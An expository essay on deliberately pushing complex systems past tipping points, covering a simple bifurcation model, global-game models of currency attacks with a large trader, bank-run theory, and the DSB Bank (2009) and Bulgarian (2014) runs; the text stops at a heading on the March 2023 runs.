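# Deliberately Pushing Complex Systems Past Tipping Points

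## What a tipping point is and how a system can be pushed past one

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system's own feedback carries it to a different state. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from Henri Poincaré's mathematics of the late nineteenth century to ecology and the study of societies from the 1970s, and to climate science somewhat later. Most of that research concerns systems that tip through drift or bad luck, but a smaller body of work deals with people who want a system to tip. Banks, pegged currencies, organizations that run on online votes, and crowds whose members copy one another absorb most shocks but give way past some threshold. Someone who knows this can sometimes produce a large effect with a small input.

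Disconnecting a few lines in a simulated power grid can cause a disproportionately large failure. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) used a standard test network of 38 transmission lines, in which a line that reaches its capacity fails and sheds its load onto its neighbours. A learning program chose and disconnected three lines, and on average over 100 runs, 8.6 lines ended up out of service.

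### Feedback, basins and bifurcations

The overloads in that grid are a case of positive feedback, a loop in which a change causes more change in the same direction. Abrams and colleagues measure the strength of a loop by its gain, g. A change of one unit produces a further change of g units after one pass around the loop. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, g exceeds one, so each pass is louder than the last and the squeal continues until someone intervenes. When g is below one, the loop amplifies the initial change by a limited amount. According to figures they cite, a degree of Arctic warming melts enough sea ice to add another 0.3 to 0.5 degrees. If we treat that as the loop gain, the total warming is roughly 1.4 to 2 degrees, so this feedback is strong but does not create a tipping point by itself.

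A stable state is one that a system returns to after a small disturbance, and its basin of attraction is the set of all states from which the system returns to it. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is in a stable state, and the rim marks the edge of the basin. A bifurcation is a value of some condition at which stable states appear, vanish or change stability. If the bowl is tilted far enough, the hollow that held the marble disappears, and the angle at which this happens is a bifurcation.

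In social systems, the feedback often comes from strategic complementarity, which means that each person gains more from an action when more people take it. *Sensitive intervention points in the post-carbon transition* (Farmer, Hepburn and colleagues, 2019) gives school strikes as an example. As more students walk out, each one risks less by joining and can hope to achieve more.

### The simplest model

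One short equation contains most of what an account of tipping needs:

dx/dt = m − x²

Here x is the state of the system (its health, say, or its level of activity), dx/dt is the speed at which the state changes, and m stands for outside conditions. While m is positive the speed is zero at two places, x = √m and x = −√m. Slightly above √m, x² exceeds m and the state falls back; slightly below, it climbs back. That makes √m the stable state. Around −√m the signs work the other way. A state just above −√m climbs all the way home, while a state just below it falls, gathers speed and reaches minus infinity in finite time. So −√m is the threshold, and the push that tips the system has to cover the distance between the two:

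√m − (−√m) = 2√m

The push needed to tip the system is 2 when m = 1 but only 0.2 when m = 0.01. Someone who watches only the state will notice little of this change, because the system still sits at a stable value and still recovers from small knocks, though more slowly, which can serve as a warning. The required push also shrinks faster as m falls. Taking 0.01 off m reduces it by about 0.01 when m is 1, but by about 0.08 when m is 0.02. The same arithmetic helps a defender, since raising m from 0.01 to 0.02 adds about eight times as much to the required push as raising it from 0.99 to 1.

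After tipping, a real bank or lake settles into another stable state and tends to stay there, whereas the equation sends it to minus infinity. Abrams and colleagues include this persistence in their definition of a tipping point, along with self-reinforcing feedback and a threshold. A slightly richer model in *Resilience of networks to environmental stress* (2017) exhibits hysteresis, meaning that the system collapses when stress rises past one level but recovers only when stress falls below a second, lower level. Restoring the conditions from just before the collapse is therefore not enough for the system to recover.

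### Slow change, shocks and change that is too fast

In *Tipping points in open systems* (2011), Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues sorted tipping into types that researchers still use, all of which fit the small equation.

In bifurcation tipping, conditions worsen slowly until the stable state disappears, without any push. As m falls to zero, √m and −√m meet and vanish (a saddle-node bifurcation), and below zero the state falls from any starting value. However, a system that crosses this threshold does not always tip. *Optimal Control of Nonautonomous Saddle Node Bifurcations* (Beekmann and Lux-Gottschalk, 2026) adds a temporary outside disturbance to the same equation and proves that each disturbance has a single critical rate. The system survives a period without any stable state if the disturbance passes faster than this rate, and tips if it passes more slowly. A defender can therefore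 still rescue a system after it has crossed the threshold, if the rescue is quick enough.

In noise tipping, conditions hold steady, but random disturbances happen to add up to enough to push the system out of its stable state. That state can be pictured as the bottom of a valley. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) makes this exact by writing the speed of change as the downhill slope of a landscape. For the equation here, the valley is (4/3)m^(3/2) deep. Its depth shrinks a thousandfold between m = 1 and m = 0.01, and the expected wait before noise carries the system over the ridge grows exponentially with depth. The paper lists separately the case where one large shock throws the system out of the valley.

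Rate tipping is the least intuitive kind. Suppose that m stays fixed but the stable state moves, because the level to which the system must adjust rises at a steady speed v. The stable state always exists, and its distance from the threshold doesn't change. But the system lags behind it, and in the moving frame the equation becomes dx/dt = m − v − x², so steady drift has the same effect as reducing m by v. When v exceeds m, the system can't keep up and tips, even though no condition has crossed a dangerous value. Ashwin and colleagues caution against judging safety by how fast a system recovers from small disturbances: in this model, combining that recovery rate with the distance to the threshold gives a safe speed four times too high, because the pull towards the stable state weakens further out.

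| Conditions (m) | Single push that tips the system | Depth of the valley | Fastest drift the system can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.011 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0013 | 0.01 |

When a system has more than one variable, whether a push tips it depends on the push's direction as well as its size. Halekotte and Feudel (2020), in *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks*, searched for the smallest shock that would push a network out of its basin, using models of the British power grid and of 59 communities of plants and their pollinators. In both kinds of network, the weak spots were sparsely connected, tree-like parts at the edge. In one plant-pollinator network from Jamaica, the smallest fatal shock lowered the abundance of all ten species in such a branch and of the one neighbour that joined it to the rest, and slightly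 raised the abundance of the other species. After the shock, the system stayed for a while near the threshold, where the forces on it are weak, before moving away, and the ten species in the branch eventually died out.

### What an actor can do

The equation suggests two ways to tip a system deliberately, and human systems add a third. Farmer and colleagues call a push on the state (x in the equation) a "kick" and a change in the system's rules (m) a "shift". Their examples are benign. Subsidies for solar power were a kick, since they lowered its cost towards the point where it can compete without them. The United Kingdom's Climate Change Act of 2008 was a shift, since it changed the conditions under which later governments decide. The two can be combined by weakening the system first, so that a smaller kick can tip it. Smith, Folke and colleagues (2026), in *Criticality and critical agency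 in societal tipping processes towards sustainability*, describe reformers who first erode what holds the present arrangement in place, then wait for a moment when a small trigger will be enough. They think research has focused on triggers and neglected the preparation.

The remaining route is to change what people expect others to do. It depends on strategic complementarity, which means that people gain by acting as others do and so must guess what others will do. Farmer and colleagues cite the theory that a few radicals can start a revolution merely by showing a silent majority that it is a majority. People revise their estimate of how many others would join them, even though their grievances and the strength of the state stay the same. A change in expectations can also lead depositors or investors to pull out, and economists analyse these situations with coordination games.

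Behzadan and Munir give a general framework for attacks on complex systems. They write a system as dx/dt = f(x, β), where x is the system's state, which may have thousands of components, and β is the environment. Passive attacks only gather information about the system's structure and behaviour. Active attacks either perturb x or manipulate the dynamics through β, to drive the system into states that the attacker wants and the system's users do not. The framework has no separate category for attacks on people's expectations. It lists false information among the attacks on "cooperation protocols", the rules by which a system's parts share information. In a human crowd, false information could alter both how many people are already leaving and how strongly the rest react to them.

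Behzadan and Munir define resilience against a given attack as the minimum cost to an adversary of using it to force the system into an undesired state. Vulnerability is the inverse of the minimum cost of doing the greatest damage the attack can achieve. They assume a cost of at least one, so vulnerability lies between zero and one. The grid needed three cuts, so its vulnerability is one third. In the small equation, if cost is proportional to the size of the push, resilience against a single push is proportional to 2√m.

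The definitions help explain security as deterrence. No system can withstand every attack, so the practical aim is to make a successful one require a lot of resources. But the scores can't always be compared. An attack on a game-playing AI scores one twelfth, measured in rounds of training, which can't be compared with the grid's one third because the units differ. More seriously for finance, the definitions count what an attacker spends but not what the attacker gains. An attack that costs a billion and earns two billion will tempt some people who would ignore a cheap attack that earns nothing.

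### How much the attacker has to know

A small push works only if the actor knows where and when to apply it. In *Controlling systems that drift through a tipping point*, Nishikawa and Ott (2014) show how small the push can be and what knowledge it requires. They wanted to steer a system away from a bad outcome, so they simulated one whose conditions drift slowly through a bifurcation, after which it must end up in one of two states, one desirable and one not. The two basins of attraction interleave at ever finer scales, so slight differences decide the outcome. For runs heading for the undesirable state, they looked for the smallest single push that would send the system to the desirable one with a probability above 90 per cent. At the best moment, that push was between 3.3 and 9.8 times the amplitude of the background noise.

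The best time to push the system came some time after the bifurcation. Earlier, noise could undo any steering as the system passed the critical point. Much later, the basin of the bad state had grown too wide for a small push to move the system out of it. Finding the right push requires knowing where the basins lie at each moment, and Nishikawa and Ott say that the method requires an accurate model of the system, which climate science, for example, did not have.

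Social systems are worse in this respect. Motter and Yang (2017), in *The Unfolding and Control of Network Cascades*, describe two ways to predict a cascade, each with a weakness. Simulation is sensitive to small errors in the model and in the measured starting state. Statistical prediction needs past cases, and the large cascades that matter most are rare. Prediction is getting easier, at least for physical systems. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) reviews machine-learning models trained on a system's behaviour under known conditions and then used to infer critical transitions under conditions not in the training data. Behzadan and Munir's simulated attacker similarly estimated the grid's dynamics from observation alone, and they warn that its success depends heavily on the quality of that estimate.

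Still, Nishikawa and Ott set themselves a harder task than a saboteur faces, because they wanted one particular outcome with as little intervention as possible. An actor who wants only collapse, whatever follows, can make up for a poor model with a bigger push. In the small equation, any push larger than 2√m is enough. Good information reduces the push needed, and money can replace some of that information. But money does not give the actor control over the aftermath, and Smith and colleagues warn that it is potentially very risky to assume that anyone can direct a social intervention to its intended result.

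### Attack, accident and ordinary exit

Behzadan and Munir define an adversarial action as "intentional manipulation" of a system's state or dynamics. Without the word "intentional", the definition would also cover a storm that brings down a power line, or a depositor who withdraws savings for fear that the bank will fail. The depositor has done nothing wrong, but the withdrawal moves the bank towards its threshold as much as an attacker's withdrawal of the same sum would.

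*Adversarial control of synchronization in complex oscillator networks* (2025) compares targeted and random disturbances in model networks of units that normally fall into step. As the networks grow, targeted disturbances break up the rhythm more and more effectively, while random ones of the same kind stay about as harmless as before. A long record of surviving accidents is therefore weak evidence that a system would survive a deliberate attack. The result also suggests that when a disturbance hits a system's weak spot precisely, there is reason to suspect it was deliberate.

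Outside a simulation, that inference is shaky. Close to a threshold, the decisive push may be no larger than everyday fluctuations, so it may not stand out in the data. The person who weakened the system and the person who tipped it may not know each other, and Smith and colleagues note that an ordinary disturbance can tip a sufficiently weakened system without anyone triggering it. Strategic complementarity also gives nearly every participant an innocent motive, because leaving is prudent once others are leaving. A prosecutor or regulator therefore needs evidence beyond the act itself, such as messages, coordination between accounts, or a financial position that pays only if the system fails. Even such a position is ambiguous, since people also take one when they have correctly seen that the system is weak.

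### When there is no clean threshold

Many things described as "at a tipping point" don't have one. Abrams and colleagues exclude smartphone adoption, which had network effects and lock-in but no sharp threshold, and gradual global warming, which they say lacks the self-reinforcing feedback that a tipping point requires. Where a threshold exists, it is seldom a single number. The Amazon rainforest's threshold depends on temperature, rainfall, carbon dioxide and fire as well as deforestation, so the forest might survive 50 per cent deforestation under some conditions and collapse at 20 per cent under others.

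Thresholds can also be imprecise. Hastings and colleagues explain that when a system cycles or behaves chaotically, the same disturbance may tip it at one point in its cycle but not at another, so one can at best give a probability of tipping. Smith and colleagues doubt that societies have fixed alternative states at all, and prefer to describe how susceptible a society is at a given time. A fragile system can still be tipped, but the distance 2√m has no exact counterpart in a bank or an electorate, so attackers and defenders usually have to guess how far the system is from its threshold.

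## How one large actor changes what many small ones do

Guesses about a target's threshold matter most when the target falls only if enough people attack it together, because each attacker must also consider what the others will guess. The simplest coordination game of this kind is usually described using speculators and a central bank that has pegged its currency to another.

### The attack game

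Many small players each decide whether to attack a target, which falls if the share who attack is at least its strength, s. An attack costs c, which is between 0 and 1, and pays 1 if the target falls. An attacker gains 1 − c if the target falls and loses c if it holds, while a player who stays out gets nothing. In the currency version, a speculator attacks by short selling, which means borrowing the currency and selling it in the hope of buying it back at a lower price. The cost c is mainly the extra interest on the borrowed currency, plus transaction costs.

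A target with s at or below 0 falls by itself, and one with s above 1 survives even if everyone attacks. For strengths in between, two outcomes are possible if everyone knows s exactly. If all the players expect an attack, each gains by joining it, and the target falls. If they all expect no attack, anyone who attacked alone would lose c, so no one does and the target stands. Because of strategic complementarity, either expectation is self-fulfilling, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model of bank runs, and the theory does not predict which outcome will occur.

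Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998 that a little private uncertainty removes this ambiguity. They turned the attack into a global game, a coordination game in which each player has a slightly noisy private signal of how strong the target is. Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004), in *Does One Soros Make a Difference?*, derive the result in a few lines. Player i sees the signal xᵢ = s + σεᵢ, where σ is the scale of the noise and εᵢ is a random error, symmetric around zero, with cumulative distribution F. Suppose that players attack when their signal is below a cut-off x*, and call the strongest target that falls s*. For that target, the share who attack is just enough:

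F((x* − s*)/σ) = s*

A player whose signal is exactly x* must be indifferent, so the chance of success has to equal the cost:

F((s* − x*)/σ) = c

Because the noise is symmetric, the two left-hand sides add up to one. So do the right-hand sides, which gives

s* = 1 − c

The result does not depend on the scale of the noise. A player at the cut-off does not know whether most others saw higher or lower signals, and so considers every share of players attacking, from 0 to 1, equally likely. The chance that the share reaches s is then 1 − s, and attacking is worthwhile if this chance exceeds c.

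With c = 0.4, every target weaker than 0.6 falls. A target of strength 0.5 would survive if nobody attacked, but the players will not all hold back. Players with very low signals attack whatever the others do. Players with slightly higher signals know this and attack too, and the same reasoning applies to each higher signal up to the cut-off. This kind of reasoning also helps the defender, since a target of strength 0.7 survives even though it would fall if everyone attacked. A defender who raises c to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 0.5 without making the target any stronger.

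### Adding one large trader

If one trader holds a share λ of the total attacking capacity and small traders hold the rest, the effect of the large trader depends on the target's strength. The weakest targets fall to the small traders alone, and the strongest hold even if the large trader joins in. Whether a target in between falls depends on whether the large trader attacks.

Suppose that the large trader has much better information than the small ones. In the middle range, this trader attacks whenever the attack will work, so a small trader who thinks the target is in that range can count on λ. Success then requires fewer small traders, and some who would have stayed out now attack. The others anticipate this, which makes them bolder in turn. At the new threshold, the large trader attacks along with a share 1 − c of the small ones, so

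s* = λ + (1 − λ)(1 − c) = 1 − c + cλ

With c = 0.4, adding a large trader who holds a quarter of the capacity raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7. The large trader could not break a target of 0.7 alone, and small traders supply nearly two thirds of the attack.

The effect shrinks or disappears if the large trader is poorly informed and the small traders are well informed. The small traders then cannot rely on the large one, who attacks a target near the threshold with a probability of only 1 − c. Corsetti and colleagues show that when λ is no larger than c, the threshold stays at 1 − c, the same as without a large trader. Better information for the large trader always raises the threshold, but greater size may not. A small increase in size can even lower it slightly, though never below 1 − c.

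These results hold when everyone's signals are very precise. With noisier signals, the large trader's presence may make some targets less likely to fall. A referee suggested that a badly informed large trader might even make small traders more timid. Simulations produced no example of this, but Corsetti and colleagues consider them inconclusive.

### When the large trader moves first and in public

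So far, all the traders have acted at the same time. If they can instead act in either of two periods and see who attacked in the first, small traders wait, because they lose nothing by waiting and may learn something. The large trader can't learn anything from traders who are waiting but can influence them by attacking early, so it moves first.

An early attack by the large trader shows the small traders that it is taking part and that its signal was low. If the large trader is poorly informed, only its commitment matters, and the threshold is again 1 − c + cλ. If the large trader visibly stays out, the threshold falls to (1 − λ)(1 − c), which is 0.45 for a trader with a quarter of the capacity.

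A large trader who is much better informed than the small traders has far more influence, because the small traders ignore their own signals and copy the large trader. Every target that a united attack could break then falls. The threshold no longer depends on the cost of attacking, c, or the size of the large trader's position, λ, so a defender gains nothing by limiting λ or by raising c to any value below 1.

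The table, calculated from Corsetti and colleagues' formulas, shows the strongest target that falls when c = 0.4 and signals are very precise.

| Large trader | With a quarter of capacity | With half of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hidden, worse informed than the others | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Hidden, better informed | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Attacks visibly, worse informed | 0.70 | 0.80 |
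| Attacks visibly, better informed | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After the market turmoil of 1998, regulators favoured making hedge funds disclose their positions. In the model, disclosing a position before other traders decide helps an attack. However, the model leaves out reasons for secrecy. A fund that is still building a position doesn't want to move the price against itself, and one with large debts may not want rivals to know what it holds. A fund that expects to have to disclose may therefore take a smaller position. The model also assumes that the large trader profits if the peg collapses. A pension fund with large investments in the country would want the peg to hold, and its presence could make an attack less likely.

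Evidence from real crises is mixed. Many observers think George Soros's fund led the attack on sterling in 1992. But Corsetti and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund study of the Asian crisis, covering events up to late 1997, which concluded that hedge funds followed other investors. A later international working group could not agree on whether manipulative trading by large players had been pivotal.

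### Laboratory tests

Market data don't show traders' private information, but experimenters can control it. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, ran 25 sessions with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. In groups of 15, students chose repeatedly between a safe payoff and a risky one, which paid only if enough of the group chose it. A higher value of Y, a number between 10 and 90, raised the risky payoff and lowered the number of students who had to choose it. In 12 sessions, each student saw only a private signal within 10 points of Y.

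About 92 per cent of first-time participants' strategies fitted a cut-off rule, as the theory predicts, but the location of the cut-off fitted less well. In the private-signal sessions with the steeper of two hurdles, the predicted cut-off was 41.8 when the safe payoff was 20, and the students' average was 42.0. When the safe payoff was 50, the prediction was 66.0 but the average was 57.0, so students attacked considerably stronger targets than the theory predicted. They still attacked less when the safe payoff was higher.

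*Experimental Analysis on the Role of A Large Speculator in Currency Crises* (Arikawa, Suzuki-Löffelholz and Taketa, 2005) compared groups with and without a large speculator. Its 70 participants at Waseda University in Tokyo played both in groups of ten equals and in groups of five where one member had the weight of six, so the total weight was always ten. Across 7,000 decisions, the presence of a large speculator roughly tripled a small player's odds of attacking on a given signal of the target's strength. The signal at which a small player was equally likely to attack or not rose from about 5.6 to 7.1 units out of ten. The players cast as the large speculator were even more willing to attack. Some of this may be due to group size, since five people are easier to coordinate than ten, whatever their weights.

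The large speculator's effect also depended on when it was present. Behaviour shifted by about eight points on the signal scale when the speculator arrived in the second half of the session, but by only about three when it was there first and then left. The published version, *Experimental analysis on the role of a large speculator in currency crises* (Taketa, Suzuki-Löffelholz and Arikawa, 2009), also reports a larger effect for entry than for exit. If that holds in markets, reimposing a limit on large positions would undo only part of the effect of lifting it. But the 2005 paper suggests a simpler explanation, that people take more risks in the second half because they are playing with money they have just won.

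*Speculative Attacks* (Cheung and Friedman, 2008) reports an experiment in which players could join or leave an attack on a weakening target at any moment during a 90-second period. Attackers gave up a steady income until the attack succeeded. Players therefore had a reason to wait while others bore that cost, but once one more attacker would be enough, they suddenly had a reason to rush. Attacks succeeded in 233 of 344 periods. Success was more likely when one speculator had three or five times the weight of the others, but five times the weight did not have a significantly larger effect than three. Better information did not add significantly to the effect either, although it is central to the theory of Corsetti and colleagues.

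A later experiment is another reason to be cautious about the exact thresholds. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, studied games in which the players differ, as large and small traders do. The global-game solution predicted choices poorly and sometimes got the direction of a change wrong. The best predictions came from a simpler rule, which assumes that players treat every possible distribution of the others' actions as equally likely. The experiments give much stronger support to the claim that a large attacker emboldens small ones than to the numbers in the table.

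### Does the single threshold survive public information?

The derivation of s* = 1 − c assumes that players share little information. If they also have public information, there is still a single threshold only if their private signals are precise enough relative to that public information. Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, argue that financial markets undermine this condition. Traders act on their private signals, which produces a public price that combines those signals. More precise private signals also make the price more informative. In their model, small noise in private signals therefore guarantees several possible outcomes, whereas the standard model has only one. They find much the same when people observe one another's actions instead of a price.

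If they are right, a target of strength 0.5 might stand for years and then fall without any change in its condition. An attacker could also try to shift the crowd from one expectation to another, which isn't possible in the same way with a single threshold.

The best reply comes from laboratory experiments. In 13 sessions, Heinemann and colleagues told everyone the true value of Y, so that theory allowed several outcomes. The students still settled on stable cut-offs. The range of Y where attacks might either succeed or fail averaged 2.6 points wide, compared with 3.7 when signals were private. Public information made attacks slightly more common, raising the chance of a successful one by about three percentage points, but it did not make them harder to predict. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), the published version of the study, reports about the same predictability in both conditions.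 Rigos (2022) also found no support for multiple outcomes in a two-player investment game where theory allowed them.

This reply is only partial, because those students decided simultaneously, with no market price and no view of what others were doing. Cheung and Friedman describe an experiment by Costain, Heinemann and Ockenfels in which players moved in sequence and attacks both succeeded and failed under similar conditions, as the critics would expect. Cheung and Friedman's own experiment varied what players could see. When three quarters of the players had to join and all had equal weight, attacks succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time if players could see both the target's strength and the number of attackers, but only about 20 per cent if they could see neither. The single threshold is therefore a better guide to attacks in which people decide separately than to attacks they can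 watch build.

### An adversary who prefers a weak target to a fallen one

In all these models, the attacker has a reason to want the target to fall, but not necessarily immediately. *The Role of Large Players in a Dynamic Currency Attack Game* (Li and Milne, 2007) models a pegged currency that becomes steadily more overvalued while speculators try to time its collapse. A richer and better informed player can either speed up or delay the collapse.

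Hirota (2025), in *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*, considers an adversary who gains from the gap between what a group could achieve and what it does. In the model, two people each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect; if only one defects, that person gets T and the other gets S, with T > R > P > S. Each also gives the other's payoff a weight w relative to their own. Mutual cooperation is stable if w is at least (T − R)/(R − S), and mutual defection is stable if w is at most (P − S)/(T − P). If T, R, P and S are 5, 4, 2 and 0, both are stable when w is between 0.25 and 0.67, so trust and distrust can each sustain themselves, as calm and attack do in the currency game.

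The adversary can change w, for instance by spreading disinformation. Pushing the pair into mutual defection destroys a surplus of 2R − 2P, which is 4 in the example, and the adversary gains that amount. But if cooperation becomes more productive over time, there will be more to destroy later. Let the surplus grow at a rate g per period, and let the adversary value a gain in the next period at a fraction δ of the same gain now. If intervention is free, waiting is better when

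δ(1 + g) > 1

At 10 per cent growth, an adversary with δ above about 0.91 waits and keeps the pair inside the fragile band, which Hirota calls "rational stagnation". If growth is slow or a collapse takes few resources to cause, the adversary triggers one immediately. If every intervention would take more resources than it gains, the adversary leaves the system alone. A patient adversary might even help the target grow, for example by quietly bringing new members into an online community while prolonging its quarrels.

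Hirota presents this adversary as an ideal type and applies it to social media and foreign influence campaigns, without testing it on data. The mathematics supports a narrower claim than the name suggests. The adversary gains nothing while the system is merely fragile and gains only when it collapses, so the model explains postponed destruction better than permanent stagnation. Even the postponement depends on leaving out what the adversary would gain after the collapse. If the group's potential would have kept growing anyway, and the adversary also gained from the group's loss in each later period, waiting would only sacrifice the first period's gain. The adversary would then do better to strike at once if intervention were free.

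## Bank runs provoked on purpose and what stops them

In a bank run, people rush to withdraw their money because others may withdraw theirs first. Banks are vulnerable to runs because they promise to repay depositors on demand but lend most of the money for years. In the Netherlands in 2009, a campaigner openly used this weakness to try to bankrupt a bank. In 2014, the Bulgarian authorities accused unnamed people of trying something similar by text message.

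### Why a sound bank can fail

The standard theory of bank runs comes from Diamond and Dybvig's *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). In their model, each person starts with 1 and can put it into an investment that returns R, which is more than 1, after two periods, but only 1 if stopped after one. After the first period, some people discover that they need their money at once, while the rest can wait. Nobody else can check who really needs it, so an ordinary insurer can't cover the risk.

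A bank can. It promises r, which is more than 1 but less than R, to anyone who withdraws early, and divides what is left at the end among those who waited. People like this arrangement in advance because it evens out good and bad luck. If a share f of depositors withdraws early, each of the others eventually gets

R(1 − rf)/(1 − f)

Suppose that R = 2, r = 1.25 and a quarter of depositors need their money early. Those who wait get 1.83, so they have no reason to leave. But the payoff from waiting falls as f rises, and at f = 0.6 it is down to 1.25. Beyond that point everyone does better by withdrawing. If they all try, the first 80 per cent in the queue get 1.25 each and the rest get nothing. As in the currency game, calm and panic are both self-fulfilling, and the threshold between them is

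f* = (R − r)/(r(R − 1))

When r = 1 the threshold is 1, so no run can start. But such a bank gives its depositors nothing they could not get by investing alone. A bank is useful to them only if it promises an r above 1, and that promise exposes it to runs.

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, almost anything that depositors see at the same time can start the panic, including a bad earnings report, a run on another bank, a gloomy government forecast and even sunspots. Taken literally, the model implies that a rumour could bring down any bank at any time. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) narrowed this conclusion by adding the noisy private signals of a global game. According to *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026), their result is that withdrawals typically begin with real weakness and can then grow because each depositor has more reason to withdraw when others do.

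### The 38th withdrawal

To see where the threshold comes from, suppose a bank owes 100 depositors 1 each. It holds 20 in cash and 80 in loans. For each 1 lent, the bank will receive 1.1 at maturity but only 0.75 if it sells the loan early. If all the depositors wait until the loans mature, the bank will have 108 to meet claims of 100, so it is solvent.

The first 20 withdrawals come out of cash and do no harm. The bank then owes 80 and will collect 88, which leaves a cushion of 8. To pay each further depositor 1, it must sell 1.33 loans that would have brought in 1.47 at maturity, so each of these withdrawals reduces the cushion by 0.47. Seventeen of them use up almost all of it. After the next one, the 38th overall, the bank owes 62 but its remaining loans will pay only 61.6.

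If loans sell for only 0.60, each withdrawal after the 20th takes 0.83 out of the cushion, and the 30th leaves too little. The sale price can be pushed down if other troubled banks are selling similar loans at the same time, as they may be. Losses on the loans themselves also lower the threshold, as the table shows.

| Each loan pays at maturity | Each loan fetches if sold early | Withdrawal that leaves too little for those who wait | Withdrawals the bank can pay before its money runs out |
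|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.75 | 38th | 80 |
| 1.10 | 0.60 | 30th | 68 |
| 1.05 | 0.75 | 31st | 80 |
| 1.05 | 0.60 | 26th | 68 |

If 25 depositors need their money anyway, someone has to frighten 13 more with a rumour to tip the bank in the first row, but only one more to tip the bank in the last row. Once the bank tips, depositors who never believed the rumour also have good reason to withdraw, because it has come true.

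### DSB Bank, October 2009

DSB Bank grew out of a Dutch loan-broking business owned by Dirk Scheringa. Its profits came mainly from very high commissions on insurance it sold with loans. The official inquiry into its failure, by the Commissie van Onderzoek DSB Bank (2010), found that the bank had little future by the summer of 2009. Complaints and stricter rules had undermined its business. It had lent too much to Scheringa's holding company, which also paid for his sports and museum ventures. When the credit crisis closed the market where it sold its loans, it had turned to savings for funding, most of which customers could withdraw at once or at short notice. In July, staff at the Dutch central bank wrote in an internal memo that they had no confidence DSB could survive the crisis alone.

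On the morning of 1 October, Pieter Lakeman, who represented dissatisfied DSB customers, went on television and urged savers to withdraw their money. He said his supporters would benefit if the bank went bankrupt. Savers withdrew more than €88 million that day. DSB's online banking stopped working at about noon, but customers could still withdraw by telephone. The bank wrongly blamed hackers for the failure. At the end of the day, the central bank announced that DSB met its solvency and liquidity requirements. Savers withdrew another €101 million the next day.

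A news report reposted by Finnewsdesk (2009) put DSB's deposits at €4.3 billion at the start of the month, so customers withdrew a little over 4 per cent in the first two days of the run. DutchNews' *DSB clients to sue Lakeman over run* (2009) reported that they had withdrawn more than €600 million, or about 14 per cent, by 11 October.

Meanwhile, five large Dutch banks offered to help rescue DSB by providing 60 per cent of new capital if the state provided the rest and guaranteed €5 billion of DSB's bonds. The state could guarantee only banks that were fundamentally healthy, and the central bank would not say that DSB was. On Sunday 11 October, the central bank asked a court for emergency powers over DSB, and the court refused. More than 500 people knew of the request or could have guessed it. Newspapers reported the request the next morning, savers began withdrawing again, and the court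 granted a second request. DSB was bankrupt a week later.

The committee concluded that without the credit crisis and Lakeman's call, DSB would not have failed in the way it did and might have survived in some form. The call also disrupted a restructuring that the central bank was preparing. Still, the committee saw the main problem as the one-sided and unprofessional way the bank was run. In the terms of the worked example, the managers had already brought the bank close to the threshold when Lakeman's call pushed it over.

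### Bulgaria, June 2014

Bulgaria had two bank runs within two weeks. According to The Conversation, customers of Corporate Commercial Bank began queuing on 16 June in the first run, and state-owned companies were reportedly withdrawing money too. The authorities closed the bank on 20 June, leaving most customers unable to withdraw their money. The bank may have had a large shortfall in its accounts. Nordea, a Nordic bank, reported that the government had doubled its deficit target for the year, to 3 per cent of GDP, to cover a possible capital shortfall at Corporate Commercial Bank.

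The cause of this first run is in dispute. Gulf Times reported that the central bank's governor called a leak a deliberate "attack" on the bank, while the prime minister blamed a "corporate clash". Some officials privately pointed to a quarrel between the bank's main owner and his political rivals.

The second run looks more clearly like provocation. On Friday 27 June, people queued for hours at First Investment Bank, the country's third largest, after receiving texts, emails and social media alerts that their deposits were not safe (EUobserver, *Bulgaria jittery after bank run 'plot'*). The central bank spoke of "an organised attack", and an interior ministry official said the senders had targeted two other banks in the same way (Business Recorder, 2014). Customers withdrew 800 million leva in all, about €410 million, twice what DSB had lost in its first two days. The bank closed early that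 Friday for logistical reasons but otherwise stayed open and able to pay.

It is harder to say how weak First Investment Bank was beforehand. In an announcement that L24 reprinted, the European Commission called Bulgaria's banking system well capitalised and highly liquid compared with those of other member states, but that describes the whole system, not this bank specifically. The Commission approved emergency support within two days, on 29 June. Its *State aid SA.39854 (2014/N)* (2014) shows that it was still dealing with a restructuring plan for the bank in November.

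The support was a credit line of 3.3 billion leva for the country's banks, four times what customers had withdrawn. Reuters' *Bulgarian depositors withdraw savings as crisis simmers* reports that on Monday 30 June only dozens of people came to take out their savings, and the bank's shares rose 20 per cent. Police had arrested four people on suspicion of trying to destabilise the banks. The arrests are weak evidence of an attack, and calling the run an attack also suited officials who had just closed another large bank. The messages were real, but the people who received them had seen the closed bank's customers lose access to their money a week before.

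Both countries considered punishing such campaigns. Bulgaria's central bank wanted prison terms for spreading malicious rumours about the financial system, according to Central Banking's *Bulgarian central bank calls for jail time after bank runs*. In the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Onderzoek DSB Bank* (2010), the finance minister promised to look into making it a crime to call for a bank run. Lakeman might not have broken a law against false rumours, because he made his appeal openly and the bank really was in trouble. But a ban on appeals to withdraw could silence people who give a fair warning.

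### The runs of March 2023

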